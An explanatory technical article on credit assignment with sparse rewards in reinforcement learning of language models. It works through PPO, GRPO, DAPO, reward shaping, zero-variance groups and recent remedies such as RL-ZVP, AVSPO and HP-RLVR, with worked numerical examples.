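# Credit assignment with sparse and outlier rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

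## How a language model learns from one score per response

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the result, and the training procedure makes the actions behind good results more likely and those behind bad results less likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. In a common setup, the model writes several solutions to a math problem, a program scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

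The model receives only one score, such as "correct" or "incorrect", for a whole response, which can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, gives a typical length of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for easy problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Working out how much each token contributed to the score is called the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) traces the name back to Minsky in 1961.

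### A response as a sequence of decisions

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token. The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the model itself, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The new state is the old text with the chosen token appended, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling.

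The reward is usually sparse, meaning that it is zero at every step except the last, when the finished response gets its score. Many reinforcement learning problems discount delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. For language models, γ is almost always 1, so the final score counts in full however long the response is.

### The policy gradient

Training needs a rule that turns scores into changes of weights. The policy gradient is that rule:

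$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens. The term after $A_t$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make this token more probable. The sign of the advantage $A_t$ determines whether the update follows that direction or reverses it, and the size of $A_t$ scales the change. Each training step samples some responses, multiplies each token's direction by its advantage, adds up the results and moves the weights a small step along the sum.

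Several choices of $A_t$ give the right direction on average. The simplest is the response's total reward, which is the same for every token. Schulman and colleagues explain that this choice is noisy because it mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the actions before and after it, and that the noise grows with length. They recommend comparing the result of each action with what the policy would have achieved by default from the same point, which gives almost the lowest noise possible.

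Under this formula, the update differs between tokens even when $A_t$ is constant. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the gradient for the chosen token's score is $A_t(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's probability. Tokens the model is nearly certain of therefore get only a small update. The gradient is $0.02A_t$ at $p = 0.98$, compared with $0.8A_t$ at $p = 0.2$.

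### PPO's value function, and why GRPO drops it

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022. PPO trains a value function $V(s)$ alongside the policy to predict the final reward from an unfinished response $s$. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, $V(s)$ estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from $s$.

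An accurate value function would solve the credit assignment problem, at least for credit based on the outcome. Appending a token leads to only one possible next state, so a token's true advantage is $V$ after it minus $V$ before it. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem. A correct first line raises the chance to 40%, and an error in the second line lowers it to zero. The first line's advantage is +0.15 and the second's is −0.40. They sum to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.25 expected at the start.

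Learned value functions are inaccurate, so PPO usually blends short and long comparisons using generalized advantage estimation, the method from the 2015 paper. A parameter λ sets the blend. At λ = 0, the advantage is the one-step change just described, which has low noise but is biased wherever $V$ is wrong. At λ = 1, it is the actual final reward minus $V(s)$, which avoids that bias but is much noisier.

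GRPO does without the value function altogether. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons. The value function is typically another model about as large as the policy, with the memory and computation that implies. And since only the last token receives a score, it is hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the others:

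$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Scoring wrong responses −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, because the normalisation removes any shift or stretch of the rewards. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

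GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question.

### The importance ratio and clipping

Generating responses is slow, so one batch of samples often serves several updates. After the first update the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the samples. The importance ratio tracks the difference for each token:

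$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

A token that the model sampled with probability 0.30 and would now produce with probability 0.36 has a ratio of 1.2. Without some limit, repeated updates on the same samples can wreck the policy. PPO's remedy, which GRPO inherits, is to clip the ratio to a band around 1:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{mean}_i\,\text{mean}_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

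The formula averages over the tokens $t$ of each response, then over the responses $i$ in the group. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1.73, the clipped term stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so it no longer raises the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, the clipped term stops lowering the token's probability once the ratio falls below 0.8.

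The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. Clipping stops further pushes on a token that has already moved far in the direction its advantage favours, but it doesn't limit the correction of a token that has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token from a failed response, with advantage −0.58, has become three times as likely as when the model sampled it. The unclipped value is −1.73 and the clipped value is −0.69. The minimum is −1.73, so the update still lowers the token's probability at full strength.

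In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training with no limit scored −0.39, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best of several alternative penalties scored 0.74. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the result supports having a limit but gives little guidance on how wide it should be for a language model. Clipping has no effect when each batch is used for only one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because every ratio is then 1.

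### What DAPO changes

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's advantage and changes five things around it.

- The clipping band becomes lopsided, from 0.8 to 1.28.
- Groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong drop out, and sampling continues until the batch is full.
- Every token in a group gets equal weight, where GRPO gives equal weight to every response.
- A penalty for excessive length grows gradually from 16,384 tokens to the limit of 20,480, so that a response just short of the limit and one just over it no longer get wildly different scores.
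- The penalty for drifting from the reference model disappears, on the view that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

The objective becomes

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\right]$$

with the condition that each group contains at least one correct and one wrong response.

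The higher ceiling matters most for rare tokens because the limit is proportional to a token's current probability. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per round of sampling, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 in one round, but over ten rounds at the ceiling, its probability can grow 11.8-fold instead of 6.2-fold.

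The change in averaging has a larger immediate effect. If a group contains a response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, GRPO gives each token in the short response ten times the weight of a token in the long one. DAPO gives every token the same weight, so the long response as a whole has ten times the influence of the short one. *DAPO* reports that GRPO's averaging failed to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long responses.

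### Where uniform credit goes wrong

Both algorithms still give every token of a response the same advantage. Consider the problem 12 × 15 + 20, whose answer is 200, and the earlier group of eight responses, two of them correct. One failed response reads "12 × 15 = 180; 180 + 20 = 210". Only the addition is wrong, yet every token gets −0.58. One successful response reads "12 × 15 = 170; 170 + 20 = 200". Its two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct and every token gets +1.73. The wrong product's positive advantage is three times the size of the right product's negative one. In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify penalizing correct steps and rewarding wrong ones as the main weakness of GRPO and DAPO.

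Even summed over the whole group, advantages can favor a wrong step. Suppose five responses correctly write 180 and one of them reaches the right answer, while three write 170 by mistake and one of them reaches the right answer by luck. The advantages sum to −0.58 for the responses that wrote 180 and +0.58 for those that wrote 170.

This error averages out over many groups. If 180 leads to the right answer more often than 170 does, its average advantage is higher, and the model learns the true product. Uniform credit therefore mainly adds noise, which more samples can reduce. This is presumably why Zhang calls it a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. When one score covers tens of thousands of tokens, the number of samples needed becomes large.

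Even perfectly precise credit assignment can reinforce unsound reasoning when the reward depends only on the outcome. In the lucky response, a perfect value function might fall from 0.25 to 0.05 after the false multiplication that gives "170", then jump to 1 after the false addition "170 + 20 = 200". The multiplication would rightly lose credit, but the addition would gain 0.95 because it produced the correct answer.

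### Token entropy

Without a value function, a method that wants to treat tokens differently needs some other signal. A cheap one is token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position. Suppose the model has just written "12 × 15 =" and assigns probability 0.98 to one next token and 0.01 to each of two others. The entropy is then 0.11 (with natural logarithms). At the start of a new line, it might assign probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four tokens, which gives an entropy of 1.28. The exponential of the entropy is a rough count of the plausible next tokens, which is 1.1 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.8.

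Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all the possible next tokens at a position, so it does not depend on which token the model samples. If the model samples one of the tokens with probability 0.01 after "12 × 15 =", that token is very surprising, but the entropy is still 0.11.

Tan and colleagues treat high entropy as a strong sign of a pivotal point in the reasoning. Their method, GTPO, compares the tokens at the same position in different correct responses and gives more reward to those with higher entropy. The link between entropy and pivotal points is plausible, but entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, while credit assignment depends on how much that token affects the final answer. Entropy can also be high when "so" and "thus" are about equally likely, even though the choice between them makes no difference to the answer.

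### What "outlier" can mean

Papers in this area use "outlier" for different things that need different remedies. It can mean an extreme reward, which is a score far from the rest of its group, such as a 10 where the others got 0 or 1. An extreme reward may reflect a rare success or a fault in the scorer. "Outlier" can also mean a response that the model seldom writes, such as a solution to 12 × 15 + 20 that counts up in fifteens, even if its reward is ordinary. A token can also be an outlier because its probability has changed greatly since sampling. For example, if the probability of "170" falls from 0.30 to 0.03, its importance ratio drops to 0.1.

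Extreme rewards, rare tokens and large probability ratios can occur separately. A common phrase can earn an extreme reward, and a token with probability 0.01 has a ratio of exactly 1 until an update changes its probability. The clipping in PPO, GRPO and DAPO depends only on how much a token's probability has changed, so it doesn't limit extreme rewards.

### Reward shaping and the 1999 theorem

Reward shaping, the older approach to sparse rewards, adds extra rewards along the way to speed up learning or steer it. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

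Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the terms cancel along a path. With γ = 1 and three steps, the additions are

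$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, so a detour adds nothing to the total bonus. In the cycling case, suppose each step has a reward of −1, so riding one step forward and one back gives −2. A bonus of 3 for forward steps alone raises that total to 1, and the cyclist can gain reward forever by repeating the loop. A potential that rises by 3 with each forward step also subtracts 3 for each step back, so the round trip gives −2 again.

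*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the potential must be zero at every final state. Otherwise, the leftover $\Phi(s_3)$ favours some endings over others. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee is for a potential that stays fixed during training, although later work extended it to some that change.

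PPO's value function can be treated as a potential Φ. Schulman and colleagues showed that if Φ is the true value function, the shaped reward for a step is an unbiased estimate of that step's advantage, so a good potential also assigns credit well.

The theorem is simpler for language models. A given text has only one history, so when γ = 1, any token bonus that depends only on the text is a difference of potentials, with the potential Φ equal to the running total of bonuses. The remaining condition, which applies at the end of the response, requires the bonuses to add up to the same total for every response to a prompt. GRPO scores whole responses and subtracts the group mean, so a constant total would have no effect. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applied potential-based shaping to GRPO, and the intermediate terms cancelled, leaving a single bonus for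 the finished response. The paper claims that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But a bonus that differs between finished responses violates the condition at the end, so the 1999 theorem alone cannot guarantee this.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that learning will go well. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the start is at −1. Halfway to the goal, the best forward step gives a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into lava gives 0.5 because the episode ends and the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero. The shaping reward for that step therefore favors the lava, even though the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total for death and success, and only the task's own reward separates them.

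Many methods for language models leave the reward unchanged and alter the advantage after normalisation. This is called advantage shaping, and the theorem does not cover it.

### Benchmarks and metrics

Most experiments in this field use mathematics, because a program can check the answers. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of school competition problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, split between two papers, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH500 and 3.3 on a year of AIME.

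Since sampling is random, researchers have the model attempt each problem many times. Mean@k, or avg@k, is the average accuracy over k attempts per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If a model solves every problem in 8 of 32 attempts, its mean@32 is 25% and its pass@32 is 100%. If it instead solves a quarter of the problems in every attempt and the rest in none, both are 25%. The standard estimate of pass@k from $n$ attempts, $c$ of them successful, is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 8 successes in 32 attempts, pass@4 is about 70%.

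AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the choice of problems can contribute a standard error of up to 9 points, compared with at most 1.6 from random sampling over 32 attempts per problem. Methods tested on the same problems share much of the error from problem choice, but small gaps between them still mean little. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time and raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. The last technique, filtering out uninformative groups, raised the score from 42 to 50. The one before it, token-level averaging, added one point, which could easily be chance. Because *DAPO* added the techniques in a fixed order, none of the gains shows what a technique would do alone.

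Results also depend heavily on the setup. Tan and colleagues ran both algorithms on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and got the opposite ranking on AIME 2024, where GRPO had a mean@32 of 28.4 and DAPO had 21.2.

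## When every response to a prompt gets the same score

The first thing to check in a GRPO run is how many groups have the same reward for every response. These zero-variance groups take as long to sample as other groups, but the model learns nothing from their rewards, and the loss curve doesn't show how many there are. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) track the share of groups in each batch whose reward standard deviation is below 10⁻⁶. This needs almost no extra computation, because GRPO already calculates the standard deviations.

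The share of prompts whose responses all get the same score is often large. In training runs by He and colleagues on six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it averaged 28% to 45%. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports 30% to 99% per batch in two runs with Qwen3 models. Across 245 training configurations, He and colleagues also found that the share in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final MATH500 accuracy. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and number of responses per prompt, which can affect accuracy directly, so the correlation doesn't show how much accuracy would rise if these prompts provided a training signal.

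### How often a group is unanimous

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$. Each response fails with probability $1-p$, and the model samples the responses independently, so all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. All succeed with probability $p^G$. The chance of a group with no signal is the sum:

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For hard prompts the first term is negligible, and the second stays high even in large groups:

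| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time also gives no signal in 44% of groups of 16.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The expected share of zero-variance groups was 44% with 8 responses per group, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result, and Bay and Yearick treat these problems as uninformative at any group size. This is too pessimistic, because a model has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time.

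### Why redistributing credit cannot help

Methods that divide credit among tokens usually multiply the response's advantage by a weight, $A_{i,t} = w_{i,t}A_i$. If $A_i$ is zero, every token's advantage is zero too, whatever the weights. Dividing the reward among tokens before normalisation doesn't help either if each response's shares add up to its original reward, because the totals are still equal.

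Bay and Yearick's formula for the GRPO update shows what is missing. With right-or-wrong rewards and before any clipping, the update from one prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradient directions of the correct and wrong responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With two correct responses out of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.433. With none, $\sigma$ is zero and there is no correct response to compare the failures with. A remedy has to obtain different responses, score them more finely, or compare them with something outside the group.

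### Resampling until groups are mixed

*DAPO* calls its filtering of unanimous groups dynamic sampling. A full batch in *DAPO* was 512 prompts with 16 responses each. If a fraction $z$ of groups is unanimous, filling the batch takes $1/(1-z)$ times as many responses. When 44% of groups are unanimous, that is 1.8 times as many, and He and colleagues measured the same increase in their own comparison. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for school mathematics, describes a much larger increase, with 3 to 9 times more samples generated per batch. *DAPO* argues that the extra time can be small, because generation time usually depends on a few very long responses anyway.

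Dynamic sampling came with an eight-point gain in *DAPO*, but it did much worse than GRPO when Le and colleagues held the number of responses fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on *DAPO*'s problem set, where the model at first solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch. Averaged over six benchmarks, GRPO reached 49.9% and dynamic sampling 35.1%. When a filter discards most groups, the same number of responses yields few updates. With three to five times as many responses, so that both methods took the same number of gradient steps, dynamic sampling reached 49.6%.

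*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports that dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and held accuracy back after a peak near step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's rule can't do this because it keeps or discards all of a prompt's responses together, so the experiment may have tested a different filter.

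Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid failures more than to repeat successes. They calculate that its filter multiplies the average advantage of a correct response by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of a wrong one by $1/(1-q^{G-1})$, where $q = 1-p$ is the failure rate. At $p=0.1$ and $G=16$, the factor is 1.00 for correct responses and 1.26 for wrong ones. These factors are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the filter also makes correct responses a larger share of the batch. This exactly offsets the difference, so the total positive and negative advantages grow by the same factor. Within each remaining group, the advantages are the same as in GRPO and still sum to zero.

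The remedy may instead work because it doubles the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half of the group is correct. This adds to the large weight GRPO already gives a lone correct response. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the remedy's average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 points higher than that of the best of GRPO, DAPO and a third method.

Dynamic sampling also does little for the hardest prompts, since it discards 85% of groups of 16 at $p=0.01$. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the resulting bias towards problems of medium difficulty and gives harder prompts more samples. The number needed can be large, since a 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 samples at $p=0.05$ and 299 at $p=0.01$. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls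 how random the responses are, based on each prompt's history.

Other methods try to reduce this waste. *Confucius3-Math* saves surplus groups with mixed scores for the next batch. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that recently gave mixed scores and samples fresh responses to them. Replaying them reduced the number of zero-variance groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy eventually plateaued at the same level as the baseline.

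### Entropy-guided advantages

Le and colleagues keep the unanimous groups and replace their zero advantages. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO and otherwise uses

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if all responses are correct} \\ -\alpha\left(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\right) & \text{if all are wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $H_{i,t}$ is the token entropy and $\alpha$ is a constant, 0.1 in the best run. Take a response whose highest entropy is 2, and suppose it contains the two positions from the earlier entropy example:

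| Position | All correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain ($H = 0.11$) | +0.011 | −0.189 |
| Uncertain ($H = 1.28$) | +0.128 | −0.072 |
| Most uncertain ($H = 2$) | +0.200 | 0 |

When every response in a group is correct, the method mainly reinforces the tokens the model chose when uncertain. When every response is wrong, it penalizes the nearly certain tokens most and the most uncertain token not at all. The aim is to keep the model exploring the same branching points.

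The updates don't quite match that aim, because each advantage is also multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is here the token's probability. In the all-wrong case, a token with probability 0.98 at the nearly certain position gets an update of −0.004, while one with probability 0.4 at the uncertain position gets −0.043. The token at the uncertain position still gets the larger update, although the formula narrows the gap.

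RL-ZVP doesn't learn from uncertainty alone, because the scorer still decides the sign and entropy only sets the size. There is a sound argument for the sign. Suppose every response gets $+c$ when its whole group is correct and $-c$ when its whole group is wrong. Ignoring clipping and length averaging, the mean push from one response is

$$c\left[p^{G-1} + (1-p)^{G-1}\right]\nabla p$$

where $p$ is again the prompt's success rate and $\nabla p$ is the direction in the weights that raises it. This holds because the gradients of correct responses, weighted by how often they occur, add up to $\nabla p$, and those of wrong responses add up to $-\nabla p$.

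The average push therefore points the right way, but $\nabla p$ shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. Pushing down failures on a prompt the model never solves adds only noise, as does pushing up successes on a prompt it always solves. The gain has to come from prompts that the model sometimes solves, but whose sampled responses all happened to get the same score.

RL-ZVP averaged 55.1% on the six benchmarks with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.9% for GRPO with the same number of responses. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RL-ZVP averaged 33.9% and GRPO 31.1%.

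It is less clear that weighting tokens by entropy caused the improvement. With the smaller model, the full method averaged 49.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for plain GRPO and 46.9% for a version that gave every token a flat advantage of +1 or −1. But a flat advantage of 1 is far larger than most of the entropy-based ones, so this test changed the size of the updates as well as their distribution. The full method is very sensitive to size, and its average fell to 46.8% when the scaling factor $\alpha$ was 0.05 and 45.8% when it was 0.3, no better than GRPO. A flat advantage of about 0.1 would have been a fairer comparison.

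### Virtual reference rewards

AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, adds $K$ imaginary rewards to a group whose responses all got the same score. These rewards count toward the mean and standard deviation but have no text, so they have no gradient of their own. $K$ grows with the share of such groups in the batch. The imaginary rewards are evenly spaced values below 1 if the real responses all scored 1, and small positive values up to 0.1 if they all scored 0.

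When eight correct responses are grouped with four imaginary rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the twelve rewards have a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.269, so each real response gets an advantage of $(1-0.833)/0.269 = +0.62$. For eight wrong responses, the imaginary rewards are 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025, and each real response gets an advantage of −0.62. The two advantages are equal in size because normalisation cancels the scale of the rewards, so the choice of 0.1 has no effect.

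The procedure therefore gives every token in a unanimous group the same constant advantage. For groups of eight, the size of this advantage ranges from 0.35 with one imaginary reward to 0.81 with eight. The argument for the sign of RL-ZVP's updates also applies here, with the same limitation on prompts that the model always fails.

AVSPO needs no extra responses. He and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of roughly 4 to 6 points after 500 steps of training on 500 problems of medium difficulty. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AVSPO scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 68.3% for dynamic sampling, 67.1% for dropping unanimous groups without replacing them, and 65.0% for GRPO. However, the GRPO baseline was weak. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same model scored 86.3% before this training, about 65% after GRPO and about 70% after AVSPO, so part of AVSPO's advantage on that benchmark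 was that it lowered accuracy less.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single imaginary reward of 0. It trains a model on unlabelled videos by rewarding agreement between the model's own answers. If all the answers agree, the imaginary 0 makes every advantage positive. But unanimous answers can all be wrong, and the update then reinforces the mistake. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by training only on questions that get the same majority answer when reworded. An imaginary 0 would not help if a scorer had marked every answer in a group wrong, because the rewards would still be equal.

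### HP-RLVR: one response and no group

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, remove the group altogether. Their method, HP-RLVR, samples one response per prompt and compares its reward $R$ with $b$, the average reward of all responses from earlier batches:

$$A_t = (R - b)\,w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\text{JSD}(p_t, q_t)}{\log 2}$$

The distribution $p_t$ is the model's original prediction for the next token, and $q_t$ is the same model's prediction when it is also given the rest of the response and the scorer's verdict. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different the two distributions are, and dividing it by $\log 2$ puts the weight between 0 and 1.

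Suppose the average past reward is 0.4 and a response fails, so $R - b = -0.4$. If hindsight changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the weight is 0.15 and the advantage is −0.06. If hindsight changes nothing, the advantage is zero. The weight measures how much the later text changes the model's prediction, which may differ from how much the token affected the outcome. The baseline is also cruder than GRPO's because it covers all prompts, so a success on an easy prompt gets the same $R - b$ as a success on a hard one.

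Chen and colleagues compared HP-RLVR with GRPO at eight responses per prompt, training for 100 steps on mathematics, programming and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Task | Speed-up over GRPO | HP-RLVR score | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.21× | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| Programming | 1.46× | 38.9% | 40.7% |
| ALFWorld | 2.30× | 62.5% | 65.3% |

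The speed-ups are well below eightfold, partly because rescoring every token takes time. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, HP-RLVR was only 0.66 times as fast as GRPO on mathematics. GRPO scored higher on programming and ALFWorld at all three model sizes, though by only 0.05 points on programming at 4 billion parameters.

On ALFWorld, GRPO's gradient was exactly zero in 1,207 of 2,792 records (43.2%) with the 4-billion-parameter model and in 1,343 of 2,739 (49.0%) with the 8-billion-parameter model. HP-RLVR had no zero records, yet GRPO scored higher with both models. Having a non-zero gradient is evidently not enough to score higher, and comparing responses to the same prompt seems to help a good deal when it works. Each method was trained only once per setting, and Chen and colleagues didn't test HP-RLVR with equal token weights, so the results don't show whether hindsight helps.

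### Hints, partial credit and reference solutions

Much of the 2026 work gives the model new information about prompts it almost never solves. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second model writes hints whenever every response in a group is wrong. It bases the hints on the problem, one failed response and a reference solution. The main model then generates a new group of responses with each hint, and the best of these groups replaces the failed one.

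A hint that gives away the key step would produce correct answers without teaching the model to find that step. Xia and colleagues therefore measure hint reliance, $\rho$: how much higher the log-probability of a correct response is with the hint than without it, averaged over the correct hinted responses. They prove that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

where $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint. If a hint raises success from 1% to 50%, $\rho$ must be at least $\log 50 = 3.9$, so any hint that rescues a very hard prompt involves considerable reliance. The reward for the hint writer favours low reliance and a success rate near one half. In practice it divides $\rho$ by the response's length, and the bound no longer applies directly. Xia and colleagues report better results than GRPO and earlier hint methods on two models, but each candidate hint requires another full group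 of responses.

Another option is to rewrite failed problems as simpler variants. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) does this and reports that up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% in earlier work.

Finer scoring may be enough when a task has several requirements. *T1* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer's command line, and many of its tasks were too hard to complete. It rewards each attempt by the number of automatic checks it passes, which separates attempts that would otherwise all score zero, provided the tasks have enough checks. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a software agent judge its own attempts in pairs, and limits the resulting bonus so that an attempt that passes the tests always outranks one that fails. When every attempt in a group fails, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo such a limit. Rewards of 0.00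 and 0.01 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1, so a small error of judgement can affect training as much as the difference between passing and failing.

The most direct approach to a group of wrong responses is to add a correct one. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) replaces one of the failures with a reference solution. In a group of eight, GRPO's formula then gives the reference an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. The paper shows that the update favours this solution over other correct ones. That matters less when the answer is a choice between two options, as in *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge which of two descriptions of emotion is better. It adds the true answer to all-wrong groups and makes a larger update when the model was less confident in that answer.

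### Matching the remedy to the group

The responses to a prompt may all be marked wrong because they were cut off or because the answer key is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, 41.6% of training responses hit the limit of 1,024 tokens, and a response cut off before its answer fails even if its reasoning is good. It therefore makes sense to read some of the failures before changing the algorithm.

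If the failures are genuine, extra sampling suits prompts with a success rate of a few percent, because the model learns best from its own correct responses. Below about 1%, partial credit suits tasks with separate checks, and hints or easier variants suit tasks without them. Using a reference solution takes less compute than hints or extra sampling, but it pulls the model towards text it would rarely write. Penalties alone, whether constant or scaled by entropy, suit all-wrong groups least when success is very rare, because they don't give the model an example of a correct response.

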